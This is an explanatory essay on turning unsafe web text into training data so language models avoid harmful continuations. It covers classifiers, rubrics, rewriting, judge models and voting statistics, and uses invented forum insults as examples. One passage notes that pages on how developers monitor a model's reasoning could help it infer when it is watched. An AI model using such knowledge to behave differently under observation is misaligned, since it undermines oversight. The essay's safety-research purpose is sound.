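# Making safe and unsafe training data from web text to teach language models to avoid harmful continuations

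## Why models continue harmful text, and why deleting bad pages is not enough

A language model is a computer program that estimates which text is likely to come next. Developers build one mostly by having it predict a huge collection of web pages, some of which contain insults, threats, scams and instructions for doing damage. A model that has learned to predict such pages can also write them. Developers usually try to prevent this by deleting the worst pages beforehand, then training the model further to behave well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, with automated filters for sexual content and personal data at the start and a separate round of safety training at the end. In that report, filters for individual harms are still only planned.

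Newer research uses the bad pages as teaching material. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had a model rewrite unsafe web pages as lessons and refusals, then trained the SafeLM family of models on the result. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta's FAIR lab, 2026) left the unsafe opening of a page unchanged and had a stronger model write a safe ending. Both groups hold that deletion alone is not enough. Whether they are right depends on what a model learns from a bad page.

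### What next-token training rewards

The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, needs no instructions and no human labels. Software cuts each page into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model guesses every token from the ones before it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write out the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. Without their division of pages into sentences, it is

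$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here x is a page, x_j is its j-th token, and π_θ is the probability that a model with adjustable weights θ assigns. The sum grows when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the page. No term depends on whether the page is true, kind or legal.

In an invented thread on a neighbourhood forum, the first poster asks people to bring their rubbish bins in after collection. The second complains that number 14 never does. The third calls the family at number 14 lazy pigs who drag the whole street down. These three posts are the prefix, the opening part of a text that the model receives. It is an unsafe prefix because it already contains abuse. The suffix is the rest of the original page, where a fourth poster says that pigs are cleaner and tells the family to move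 out. During pretraining, the sum above rises when the model assigns a higher probability to the fourth post, given the first three. Over many such threads, the model is trained to predict that insults follow insults. If a user later pastes in another quarrel, the most likely continuation (any text that comes after a prefix, including the model's own) is another insult.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) makes the same point in terms of speakers. A writer's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so a model that can infer what kind of person is writing will predict the next words better. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many voices, including the angry neighbour's, and later training assembles a polite assistant from fragments of them. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, and the simpler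 argument from the training objective does not depend on it.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested how often language models continue text with toxic language. It took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, sampled evenly across four levels of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Several models each wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and the Perspective API, a commercial classifier for rude or disrespectful comments, scored them. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of toxic prompts and 50% of harmless ones; GPT-2's figures were 88% and 48%. The test is strict, since one toxic continuation in 25 counts as a failure. The classifier also overrates the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, which could account for some of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, though hardly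 all of it. The harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which insults commonly follow.

The human writers of those sentences showed no such carry-over, since a more toxic first half went with a very slightly less toxic second half. However, the comparison is skewed in people's favor. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a later model given the same test, attributes the high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to how Gehman's group sampled the sentences. The toxicity of GLaM's own continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

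Gehman and colleagues also tried to fix GPT-2 by training it further on only non-toxic web documents. Its rate of toxic output after toxic prompts fell from 88% to 59%. They wondered whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text it has learned to predict.

### Repair after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using three kinds of update. Supervised training shows the model a prompt with a good answer and raises the probability of that answer. Preference training shows it two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a second language model, called a judge. Developers call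 an answer or continuation that they sample from the model during training a rollout.

A good deal of evidence suggests that none of the three removes what a model learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues argue that "alignment is not unlearning", because post-training suppresses or redirects a harmful capability, and clever prompts or a little more training can bring it back. Korbak and colleagues similarly observe that the standard recipe has a model learn undesirable behaviour and then try to unlearn it, although large models are quite resistant to forgetting. A natural alternative is to delete the bad pages before pretraining.

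### The case against deletion alone

Tan and colleagues object that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn to steer away from it, and that it will encounter such text anyway. A user may paste in the thread about the bins and ask for a reply to post, another may be abusive, or the model may work from a document that somebody else wrote in a rage. If unsafe pages are deleted, the training objective does not constrain the probabilities the model assigns after an unsafe prefix. When a user supplies such a prefix, the model extrapolates those probabilities from pages about other things, and nothing ensures that the result is polite. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest pages raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

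Deleting toxic pages may also make it harder for a model to recognize toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a toy model that had fewer internal dimensions than kinds of sequence to represent, so the representations had to share directions. When one kind of sequence was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped heavily with the others, and the overlap shrank as examples of it became more common. Toxic text may be similarly rare in a heavily filtered corpus. Li's group then trained a series of small language models on a clean web corpus with growing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations identified toxic text more accurately in a model that had trained on 4chan. Pushing the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generated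 text also worked better on such models, up to a point.

The base models grew more toxic with every addition of toxic text, and the benefit appeared only after the correction. This result therefore supports keeping raw toxic text in the training data only if a correction follows.

Deleting every disturbing page would also remove history. Maini and colleagues want a model to learn about the Holocaust and lynching in the United States, and to understand that they were atrocities. Korbak and colleagues add that heavy filtering weakens a model's general abilities and can amplify social biases. Gehman and colleagues warned of one way this bias could arise. Filtering by the Perspective API's scores could remove too much text by African American authors, because the classifier tends to mark their English as toxic.

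### What deletion does better

For pages that are harmful because of the facts they contain, however, the weakness of post-training is a reason to delete them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for models whose weights anyone can download. Training a finished model to withhold a fact seems to leave the fact in the model, and an outsider with the weights can recover it with a little more training. If the model never learned the fact, the outsider has to teach it from scratch. The experiments with biology text in *Deep Ignorance* support this, although a filtered model can still use the missing information when a user pastes it into the prompt.

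The two sides are partly talking about different pages. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering depends on whether the aim is to keep out knowledge or propensities. Deleting documents can keep out precise knowledge that comes from a small number of them. Propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, need no special information, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. For these, they suggest, exposing the model to harmful text with guidance may work better than keeping it ignorant.

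Rathi and Radford suggest a mechanism that would explain such a line. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical tokens from the training data. They then taught the resulting model to refuse medical questions, and it learned this better than an unfiltered model did. A model trained without whole medical documents did worse, and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because "lazy", "pigs" and "move out" are ordinary words that occur all over the web. They are abusive here because they are used against the family at number 14.

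By this test, the forum thread is a poor candidate for deletion because it contains no information worth withholding, but a working recipe for a nerve agent is a good one. Plenty of material is harder to classify. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how text about AI systems shapes the behaviour of models trained on it, gives the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Those pages contain no abuse, but the paper lists them among the things that may still need filtering because they could help a model infer when somebody is watching.

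### Four ways to treat the thread

Deleting the thread is the simplest treatment. Korbak and colleagues express it as a change to the objective, in which a page contributes its usual log probability if its average classifier score is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. Because the score is an average, a thread of forty posts may be kept despite three vicious ones, while a short thread with one vicious post falls below the threshold and is deleted, including the reasonable complaint about bins. Rathi and Radford exclude only the offending tokens, either by hiding them from the model or by letting the model read them without training it to predict them. They caution that in the second version the model may still form some representation of what it reads.

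A developer can instead rewrite the whole page, as Maini and colleagues did. One of their examples turns a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it was wrong. The bins thread might become a short lesson on how quarrels between neighbours get out of hand. Rewriting keeps the subject and changes the tone, but it removes the insults from the input as well as the output, so, as Tan and colleagues point out, the model no longer gets any exposure to unsafe text. It learns to discuss hostility calmly, but that is a different skill from responding calmly to hostile text.

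Their own method keeps the prefix and replaces the unsafe suffix with a rewrite, a safe continuation written by a stronger model that has already been through post-training. The first three posts stay the same, insult included, but the fourth poster might now write: "I'm fed up with the bins too, but calling people pigs won't shift them. Has anyone knocked at 14? I'll go round on Thursday." Training then raises the probability of this post given the first three, whereas ordinary pretraining would have raised the probability of the pile-on. Of the four treatments, only this one directly trains the model to follow a hostile opening with a decent reply. The rewrite is a forum post in a neighbour's voice rather than a refusal, because nobody in the thread has asked for anything. The method suits harmful knowledge less well, because if the prefix were half a recipe for a poison, the training text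 would still contain that half, even with a harmless ending attached.

The last treatment keeps all the text and adds a warning. Minder and colleagues insert a reflection, a short synthetic comment that judges the text before it. A model writes the comment in the first person, using a set of written principles and only the text before the insertion point. After the third post, the comment might be that the complaint about the bins is fair but the name-calling is not. The fourth post follows unaltered, and the model trains on that too. It therefore learns to predict both the pile-on and, in a separate voice with its own marker, criticism of what came before. The method then depends on post-training to attach the assistant to the second voice. Korbak and colleagues tried a shorter version, putting a good or bad label before every sentence and then prompting the trained model with the good label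 to get good text.

The SafeLM recipe combines these treatments. It rewrites mildly harmful pages, turns the worst into refusals and puts warning tags into unsafe passages, so what happened to the bins thread would depend on its classifier score.

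## Finding the unsafe pages in a web corpus

Before anyone can rewrite the bins thread or insert a warning into it, they have to find it. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so software chooses the pages. The two main projects differed in how many unsafe pages they needed to find. Tan and colleagues needed only enough to train on, so they could miss most of the unsafe pages in the corpus. Maini and colleagues sorted a whole corpus, so any harmful page they scored as safe would go into training unchanged.

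### A filter made from existing tags

Tan and colleagues took their unsafe pages from RedPajama, an open collection of web text that comes with measurements of its pages, such as word counts and numbers of curse words. Developers normally use these to throw away junk. Tan's group started from the recommended rules for doing so, then added a rule that keeps only offensive pages. In the code they published, a page must pass all of these checks:

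1. It has between 50 and 100,000 words. (A comment in the code gives the upper limit as 10,000.)
2. Its words average between 3 and 10 characters.
3. It has at most one symbol for every ten words.
4. No more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point.
5. Its most common pair of words accounts for at most 20% of its characters.
6. It contains at least five words from a list of curse words, and its web domain is on a blocklist.

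Checks 1 to 5 remove menus, tables of links and spam that repeats one phrase, leaving mostly running prose. Prose suits the method because a model can't learn much about continuing a text from a list of links.

Tan and colleagues describe check 6 as looking for curse words *or* blocklisted content, but the code requires both. If they ran the code as published, a football forum full of swearing on an ordinary domain would fail the check, and so would a polite essay in favor of racial segregation on a blocklisted domain. An "or" rule would have passed both, along with many harmless pages.

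The filter therefore favors swearing on disreputable sites. Web blocklists commonly cover pornography, gambling and hacking, so pornographic stories are probably well represented. The filter also favors long pages, because the threshold of five curse words doesn't change with length. A 50-word post must average one curse word in every ten words to qualify, compared with one in 20,000 for a 100,000-word novel. The filter probably misses the bins thread, since "lazy pigs" is unlikely to be on a list of curse words and a neighborhood forum is unlikely to be on a blocklist. It misses polite scams and dangerous medical advice for the same reason.

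These omissions are tolerable if the aim is to collect examples. Tan's group got 257,154 training samples from the filter and did not need every unsafe page in RedPajama. False alarms also do fairly little harm, because the model that writes the safe endings was trained to copy safe text unchanged. A narrow sample is the greater danger, since a model trained mostly on obscene stories may not learn how to respond to a sneering remark.

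### Scoring every page from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues criticize profanity checkers and filters on web addresses, the two ingredients of check 6, because they miss subtler kinds of harm. They gave each page a safety score instead. The score comes from a written rubric, which describes how unsuitable a page is for a general audience:

| Safety score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable, even for children |
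| 1 | Mild swearing; passing references to alcohol or romance |
| 2 | Minor personal insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes about social groups; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs and strong profanity; extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Hate speech and threats; instructions for illegal or harmful acts; personal details published without consent |

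A language model reads the page with this rubric and gives it the highest score that anything in it earns, along with a few words of explanation, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice". The model does not add scores together, so a page with ten minor insults still gets a 2.

The scale mixes offensiveness with danger. Publishing a stranger's home address scores 5, the same as instructions for a crime, and a newspaper's brief report of a stabbing could score 3. The boundaries between scores also depend on judgment. In the bins thread, "lazy pigs" might be a minor personal insult, which scores 2, or an aggressive derogatory term, which scores 4. Under the SafeLM recipe, that score determines whether the thread is turned into a lesson or a refusal.

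Maini's group had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, use the rubric to label a sample of FineWeb, a large cleaned collection of web pages. They kept some of the labels for testing and used the rest to develop two cheaper scorers that could run over a whole corpus.

One of them is an embedding classifier. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an added layer turns those numbers into a probability for each of the six scores. FineWeb's makers had already run simple toxicity filters over it, so a classifier trained on FineWeb alone would have few bad pages to learn from. The group therefore added 9,000 harsher texts to 30,000 FineWeb pages: 3,000 examples from 4chan spread over 24 categories of unsafe content, 3,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen (a machine-generated collection of hate speech), and 3,000 toxic comments from a public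 dataset by Jigsaw (the Google unit behind the Perspective API). That makes 39,000 examples, although the paper's abstract mentions 10,000 labelled ones.

Safe pages still dominated this mixture, and a classifier can do well on such data by calling nearly everything safe. To discourage that, Maini and colleagues made errors on unsafe pages more expensive. In symbols, training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i \left(-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)\right), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = 0 \\ \lambda & \text{if } y_i > 0 \end{cases}$$

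where x_i is a text, y_i its labelled score, and p the probability that the classifier gives to that score. The group set λ to 100 for the larger embedding models, so that an error on an unsafe page cost as much as 100 equally bad errors on safe ones.

Embedding models can only process a limited amount of text at once (512 tokens for the one in the SafeLM pipeline), so the classifier scores a long page in chunks and keeps the highest score. One vicious post in a thread of forty can give the whole thread a high score. Korbak's group averages the scores instead, so the same thread might not be flagged. However, keeping the highest score also gives a long page more chances of a false alarm.

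The other scorer, the open language model Qwen 2.5-7B, scores each page using the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini. The group chose it after trying several small models on 128 FineWeb pages. The LLaMA models did not follow the required answer format about a quarter of the time. When the group forced the format, these models could no longer reason before answering, and they often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0.

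The final safety score is the higher of the two results:

$$s(\text{page}) = \max\left(s_{\text{Qwen}}(\text{page}),\ \max_{c}\, s_{\text{emb}}(c)\right)$$

where c runs over the chunks of the page. A scorer can therefore raise the other's score but never lower it. If Qwen overlooks a threat, the embedding classifier may still catch it. If Qwen imagines one, nothing corrects it.

### How many unsafe pages the score catches

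Maini and colleagues tested the scorers on held-out FineWeb labels. The main measure was recall, the share of unsafe pages that a scorer finds. They calculated it twice, first counting pages that scored 1 or higher as unsafe, then only those that scored 3 or higher. They also reported F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged pages that are unsafe). Their F1 is an average over all six scores, so it is higher when a scorer gets the exact score right.

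| Scorer | Recall, score 1 or above | Recall, score 3 or above | F1 over six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 10% | 26% | – |
| Embedding classifier (gte-base) | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Embedding classifier (gte-large) | 89% | 66% | 0.45 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 90% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Qwen and gte-base, higher score | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

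The combined scorer missed about 5% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, and a quarter of those scored 3 or above. The second figure includes pages that the SafeLM recipe still rewrites, such as one that deserved a 4 but got a 2. The dangerous mistake is to give such a page a 0, and the 5% miss rate suggests that this is fairly rare.

The profanity checker, which developers had used to filter the Pile, an older and widely used training corpus, found fewer than one in ten of the pages scored 3 or above. This suggests that word lists are a poor way to find unsafe pages. RedPajama's curse-word count is a different tool on different data, but it probably misses similar pages. Tan's rule narrows the search further by requiring a blocklisted domain.

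Llama Guard may be better than this test suggests. Meta built it to check conversations with AI systems, and it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". There is no reason to expect it to flag mild swearing or investment tips without a disclaimer, both of which the SafeLM rubric penalizes. The test also favors Qwen, because it measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen used the same instructions. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges a kind of page, a scorer that makes the same mistake gets credit for it, so the test could easily miss the kind of dialect bias that Gehman's group warned about.

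### False alarms, and why the group accepted them

Maini and colleagues give examples of harmless pages that their candidate models flagged. A blog post about a student's robotic sunglasses opens with a joke that the earth will soon end "in a merciful ball of fire" and that a glowing ball in the sky is sending out radiation. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave it a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure. LLaMA 3.1-3B gave a 3 to a page of rainfall forecasts for a valley in British Columbia, partly for "financial advice". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for "illegal activity".

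None of these came from the two scorers the group finally used, but the combination of those two also makes this kind of mistake. The group acknowledges that its stricter scorers overrate pages whose true score is 0. In the table above, the combined scorer finds more unsafe pages than the gte-base classifier alone but has a lower F1, which is a sign of this.

False alarms add up because most pages are harmless. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 pages are unsafe, and that a scorer wrongly flags one harmless page in ten. With 95% recall, it finds about 48 of the unsafe pages but also flags 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flagged pages are mistakes. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical because the group's comparison table does not include precision, but the arithmetic is similar for any small share of unsafe pages.

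The group preferred recall because missing a harmful page does more damage than flagging a harmless one. A harmful page with a score of 0 goes into the safe part of the training data and is not checked again. A harmless page with too high a score is still useful for training, because the group rewrites flagged pages instead of deleting them. But the rewriting takes extra computing and can produce odd training examples. With a score of 4, the sunglasses post would become the basis for a conversation in which an assistant politely declines a request, and enough examples like that could plausibly teach over-refusal. Precision would matter more to a developer who deleted flagged pages, since each false alarm would remove a good page from the training data. Maini and colleagues note that other uses may call for a scorer with a better F1.

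### How much of a corpus is harmful

Maini and colleagues want anyone who releases a training corpus to publish a data safety report card with it. The card gives the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the number of phrases per million tokens associated with 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate, election fraud and weapons of mass destruction. Infini-gram, a search engine for exact phrases, counts them without the need to run a model over the whole corpus. In their data, pages with lower safety scores contained fewer of these phrases, and rewritten pages contained fewer than the originals.

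The phrase counts are a crude measure of harm. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "do it yourself", "give up" and "suicide hotline", so a page of plumbing tips adds to that count, as does a charity's page for people in crisis. The list for privacy includes "home address" and "medical record". The bins thread adds to none of the counts. The counts are more useful for comparing two versions of the same corpus than for estimating how much harm is in either. On their project page, Maini and colleagues offer a version of the embedding classifier for download but list the report cards as still to come.

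Minder and colleagues ran the SafeLM classifier on about 500 million documents, or 500 billion tokens, from Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. Documents that scored 3 or above contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total.

The 5.5% figure counts every token in a flagged document, even if only one sentence led to the score, so it isn't the share of text that is abusive. A brief mention of a crime can be enough for a 3. The cut-off also excludes minor personal insults, so the bins thread would be among the other 94.5% if it scored 2.

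Classifier errors push the figure in both directions, since false alarms inflate it and misses reduce it. If F is the flagged share, the true share is

$$H = F \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

because precision × F is the harmful text that the classifier found, and recall is the fraction of all harmful text that this represents. With the combined scorer's 75% recall at a score of 3 or above, the true share would be about 3.7% if half of the flagged text deserved its score, and 6.6% if nine tenths of it did. The version that Maini's group released is the gte-large classifier, whose recall at that level was 66%, and with it the same sums give 4.2% and 7.6%. These are rough estimates. Maini and colleagues measured recall on pages from FineWeb rather than on tokens from Dolma 3, and the precision values here are guesses.

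## Cutting pages into examples, labelling them and splitting the data

After filtering pages by curse words and blocklisted domains, Tan and colleagues cut each remaining page at a random point to give the model an opening to continue. They train a separate judge to assess whether the continuations are acceptable, which requires its own labelled examples.

### Where the cut falls

The text before the cut becomes the prefix, and the 128 tokens after it, roughly 95 English words, become the suffix. The cut may fall anywhere relative to the harmful text, because the filter counts curse words over the whole page. Suppose the bins thread had passed the filter. If the cut came after the first post, the prefix would be a polite request, and a rewritten suffix would train the model not to turn a civil thread nasty, which ordinary clean text also teaches. If the cut came after the third post, the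 prefix would include the insult, as the method intends. If it came near the end, the prefix might hold the whole quarrel and the suffix a question about recycling, so the model would learn from an example in which someone changed the subject.

On long pages, most cuts probably produce a harmless suffix. If a 3,000-word page has five curse words, one every 600 words, a 95-word suffix has about a 16% chance of containing one. Suffixes without one might be offensive in some other way, but many would be ordinary prose that needs no rewriting.

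To test only on unsafe prefixes, Tan's group had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, label every prefix in the validation and test splits eight times, and kept only those labelled "unsafe" all eight times. The appendix describes no such check for the training split, so an unknown share of the 257,154 training samples begins with a harmless prefix. The total therefore overstates how many samples train the model to steer away from unsafe text. The harmless prefixes may still be useful, because a model trained only on abuse might treat every forum post as hostile.

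### Eight votes out of eight

A language model draws its answers partly at random, so it can call the same text unsafe on one try and safe on the next. If p is the probability that a single vote on a text is "unsafe", and the votes are independent, then

$$P(\text{eight unsafe votes}) = p^8, \qquad P(\text{eight safe votes}) = (1-p)^8$$

For p = 0.9 the first of these is 0.43. A text that the model calls unsafe nine times out of ten therefore fails the test more often than it passes. A simple majority would almost always keep it:

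| Chance that one vote is "unsafe" | All eight votes "unsafe" | At least five of eight "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 66% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 43% | 99% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 70% | 6% | 81% |
| 60% | 2% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 36% |

Requiring eight unanimous votes favours blatant material, because a text that each vote marks unsafe with 99% probability is sixteen times as likely to be kept as one at 70%. The rule also nearly eliminates accidental labels. A single vote would mark a text at 90% as safe one time in ten, but all eight votes would do so only about once in 100 million tries. Discarding more than half of the good examples is reasonable when raw text is plentiful and the labels will train another model.

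The test set leaves out most borderline cases. If GPT-OSS-120B called the first three posts of the bins thread unsafe 60% of the time, the thread would have a 2% chance of entering the test set. A good score on that test would be stronger evidence of how a model behaves after plainly vile text than after posts by sneering neighbours.

The 43% figure holds for one text with p = 0.9. The independence assumption is fair for a single text, because each vote comes from a fresh random seed. Across a collection, p varies. If half the texts had p = 1 and half had p = 0.8, the average would still be 0.9, but about 58% of the texts would get eight matching votes. Unanimity mostly separates texts the model labels consistently from those on which its votes vary.

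That certainty can be misplaced. Eight votes from one model are far weaker evidence about the truth than eight separate opinions, because any quirk in the model affects all of them. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough size for the loss. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same item, then n votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) measured ρ at 0.34 to 0.51 for language models that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users. Its panels of 16 votes were worth about 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. With the same correlations, eight votes would be worth about 1.8 to 2.4. Predicting what customers will click on is much harder than spotting a slur, so the figure for safety labels could be quite different.

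### The safety judge and its undefined word

Tan and colleagues also used unanimous voting to make labels for their judge. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large post-trained model from Meta, labelled each of a set of RedPajama suffixes "safe" or "unsafe" eight times. The group kept a suffix only if all eight labels matched, which gave 3,192 samples for training and 512 for validation.

The judge is a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because it has to score up to 16 rollouts for every prefix during the main training. The group trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each text, the judge writes 16 verdicts, each with a few lines of reasoning. A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge to copy. The judge began close to random guessing, and its average reward on the safety task levelled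 off at 0.94 after about 100 of the 500 training steps.

The 0.94 figure measures agreement with the larger Llama on texts that were easy for it to label. The validation samples were also easy, since they passed the same vote. During the main training, the judge scores whatever the model writes, including a lot of the kind of borderline text that the vote removed. The group reduces this problem by having the judge vote five times on each rollout and averaging the votes, so a borderline rollout can score 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0 or 1.

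Tan's group instructs its judge, Llama, to say whether a text is safe, reason briefly, and finish with "YES" or "NO". The instructions don't define "safe", list harms or give examples, and they don't state that "YES" means safe, although that is the natural reading. Maini and colleagues gave their scorers a rubric with six levels, so a reader can look up why minor insults score 2. With Tan's group, the boundary between safe and unsafe depends on Llama's own post-training. A developer can find out how Llama labels a recipe for home-made wine, a newspaper report of a stabbing or an explicit page of sex education only by running the model.

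A vague instruction covers harms that the author of a rubric might have forgotten, and it is easy to replace. Tan and colleagues point out that a different prompt would direct the same method towards factual accuracy or general quality. Unanimous voting also removes texts that Llama labels inconsistently, but it keeps those that Llama consistently mislabels. If Llama always mistook African American English for abuse, all eight votes would agree and nothing in them would reveal the error.

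The judge also reads the suffix alone. The prefix is often vile, and a judge that read both might rate every continuation as harmful because of it. But many replies are harmful only because of what they reply to. Suppose the third poster in the bins thread had proposed slashing the family's tyres, and the model continued: "Great idea, count me in. Saturday after dark?" Read alone, this could be about something harmless. A decent reply, such as "nobody is slashing anybody's tyres", may look worse because it mentions a crime.

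In a second judgment, on quality, the judge gets the prefix and two continuations and picks the more coherent one, or the more factual and better written one if both are coherent. "Great idea, count me in" is a coherent reply to the proposal about the tyres. It could therefore pass both judgments, because the safety judgment ignores the prefix and the quality judgment ignores safety. A suffix containing the second half of a set of dangerous instructions would also pass as safe if its steps looked innocent, such as stirring and cooling. Catching such cases would require a safety judgment that covers the prefix and suffix together.

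### Spoiled endings for the quality judge

The same small Llama also learned to judge quality, which required pairs of continuations in which one was known to be better. To make these pairs, Tan's group cut pages from SlimPajama, a much more strictly filtered version of RedPajama, into prefixes and suffixes. They then told Llama-3.3-70B to write a version of each suffix that closely resembled the original but contained "some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content". No one has to vote on which continuation is better, because the original is better by construction.

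The difference can be subtle. In an invented example, a page about Scottish railways continues with the collapse of the Tay Bridge in 1879, and the spoiled suffix changes the year to 1897. Both versions are equally fluent and fit the prefix equally well, so only a judge that knows or can infer the date has a reason to prefer one.

Each pair became two training samples, one with the original first and one with the spoiled version first, so that the judge could not earn rewards by always choosing the same position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a preference for whichever answer comes first can skew even a majority vote over repeated trials, because the preference recurs in each one.

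Models without special training did poorly on this task. Tan and colleagues tested four of them on spoiled pairs from seven kinds of source, including Wikipedia, books, computer code and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Random guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.1-8B, which later became the judge, scored between 45% and 56%. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 66% on Stack Exchange and 85% on Wikipedia, although it had written the spoiled versions itself. Two versions of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did little better than the plain models of the same size.

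After training, the 8B judge scored above 90% on held-out pairs. It beat a model almost nine times its size at finding false dates and wrong technical answers, which is a little surprising, since training on 75,432 samples can't have taught it that many facts. Many of the planted errors may have been crude, or the judge may have learned a shortcut. The original suffix stops at the 128th token, often mid-sentence, whereas a model asked to write a modified version would tend to finish its last sentence. Tan's group found that the untrained models favoured continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context, even when told to ignore completeness, and they report that training helps to fix this. If the modified versions did end more neatly, training could have fixed it by rewarding the judge for choosing the unfinished ending, even though an unfinished ending doesn't indicate quality.

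This kind of shortcut would do limited damage in the main training, where all the rollouts stop at 128 tokens, so cut-off endings would not separate them. The judge would have to rely on whatever else it had learned, and the 90% figure would overstate how well that works.

### Separate pages, shared mistakes

Each model trained on its own part of the data. The paper uses "policy model" for the model the work is meant to improve, to distinguish it from the judge and the rewriter.

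| Model | Corpus | How the group chose or made the samples | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, quality | SlimPajama | Original suffixes paired with spoiled ones | 75,432 |
| Judge, safety | RedPajama | Suffixes with eight matching votes | 3,192 |
| Rewriter | RedPajama | Suffixes with eight matching votes | 73,080 |
| Policy model, for safety | RedPajama | Pages that passed the tag filter | 257,154 |
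| Policy model, for quality or factuality | SlimPajama | The corpus's own stricter filtering | 983,520 |

The judge got 24 quality samples for every safety sample. It may have needed fewer safety samples, because its safety reward stopped rising early. A shortage of labelled text was probably not the reason, since the same voting procedure supplied 73,080 suffixes for the rewriter. The policy model's 257,154 samples are a small amount of text by pretraining standards. If each supplies one suffix, the model learns to write about 33 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Minder and colleagues flagged as harmful in Dolma 3.

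Tan and colleagues say they kept the subsets separate for fairness. Overlap could also bias the judge, which learns to prefer a page's original suffix to a spoiled copy. In the main safety training, the judge compares the original suffix with the model's rollouts. If the policy model trained on the same pages, the judge might recognize the original and prefer it to a better rollout. Test pages must also be kept separate, because a model that has trained on a page may reproduce its rewrite from memory instead of showing how it handles a new quarrel.

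Assigning each page to only one subset can still leave the same text in several, because the web is full of copies. For example, a rant posted on two forums can end up in both the judge's subset and the policy model's. All the models had also trained on huge collections of web text before the project began, and these may well have included some of the test pages.

Labelling errors pass between the splits even more easily. Llama-3.3-70B supplied the spoiled suffixes and the labels for both the safety judge and the rewriter. The safety judge then helped to train the rewriter and scored the policy model's rollouts. If Llama-3.3-70B wrongly labelled blunt medical advice as harmful, the judge would learn that error from one set of pages and the policy model would learn to avoid such advice on another, even though the two sets shared no pages.

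For the safety tests, Tan's group switched to GPT-OSS-120B, which comes from a different developer. This is a safeguard because a policy model can't score well merely by satisfying the small Llama. A new judge can also disagree quite often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that one judge matched its own verdicts 86% of the time when its answers were sampled at random, but different judges matched each other only 76% of the time. However, the new judge used the same instructions, which didn't define "safe", and it couldn't see the prefix either. A reply such as "Great idea, count me in" could therefore pass in both training and testing.

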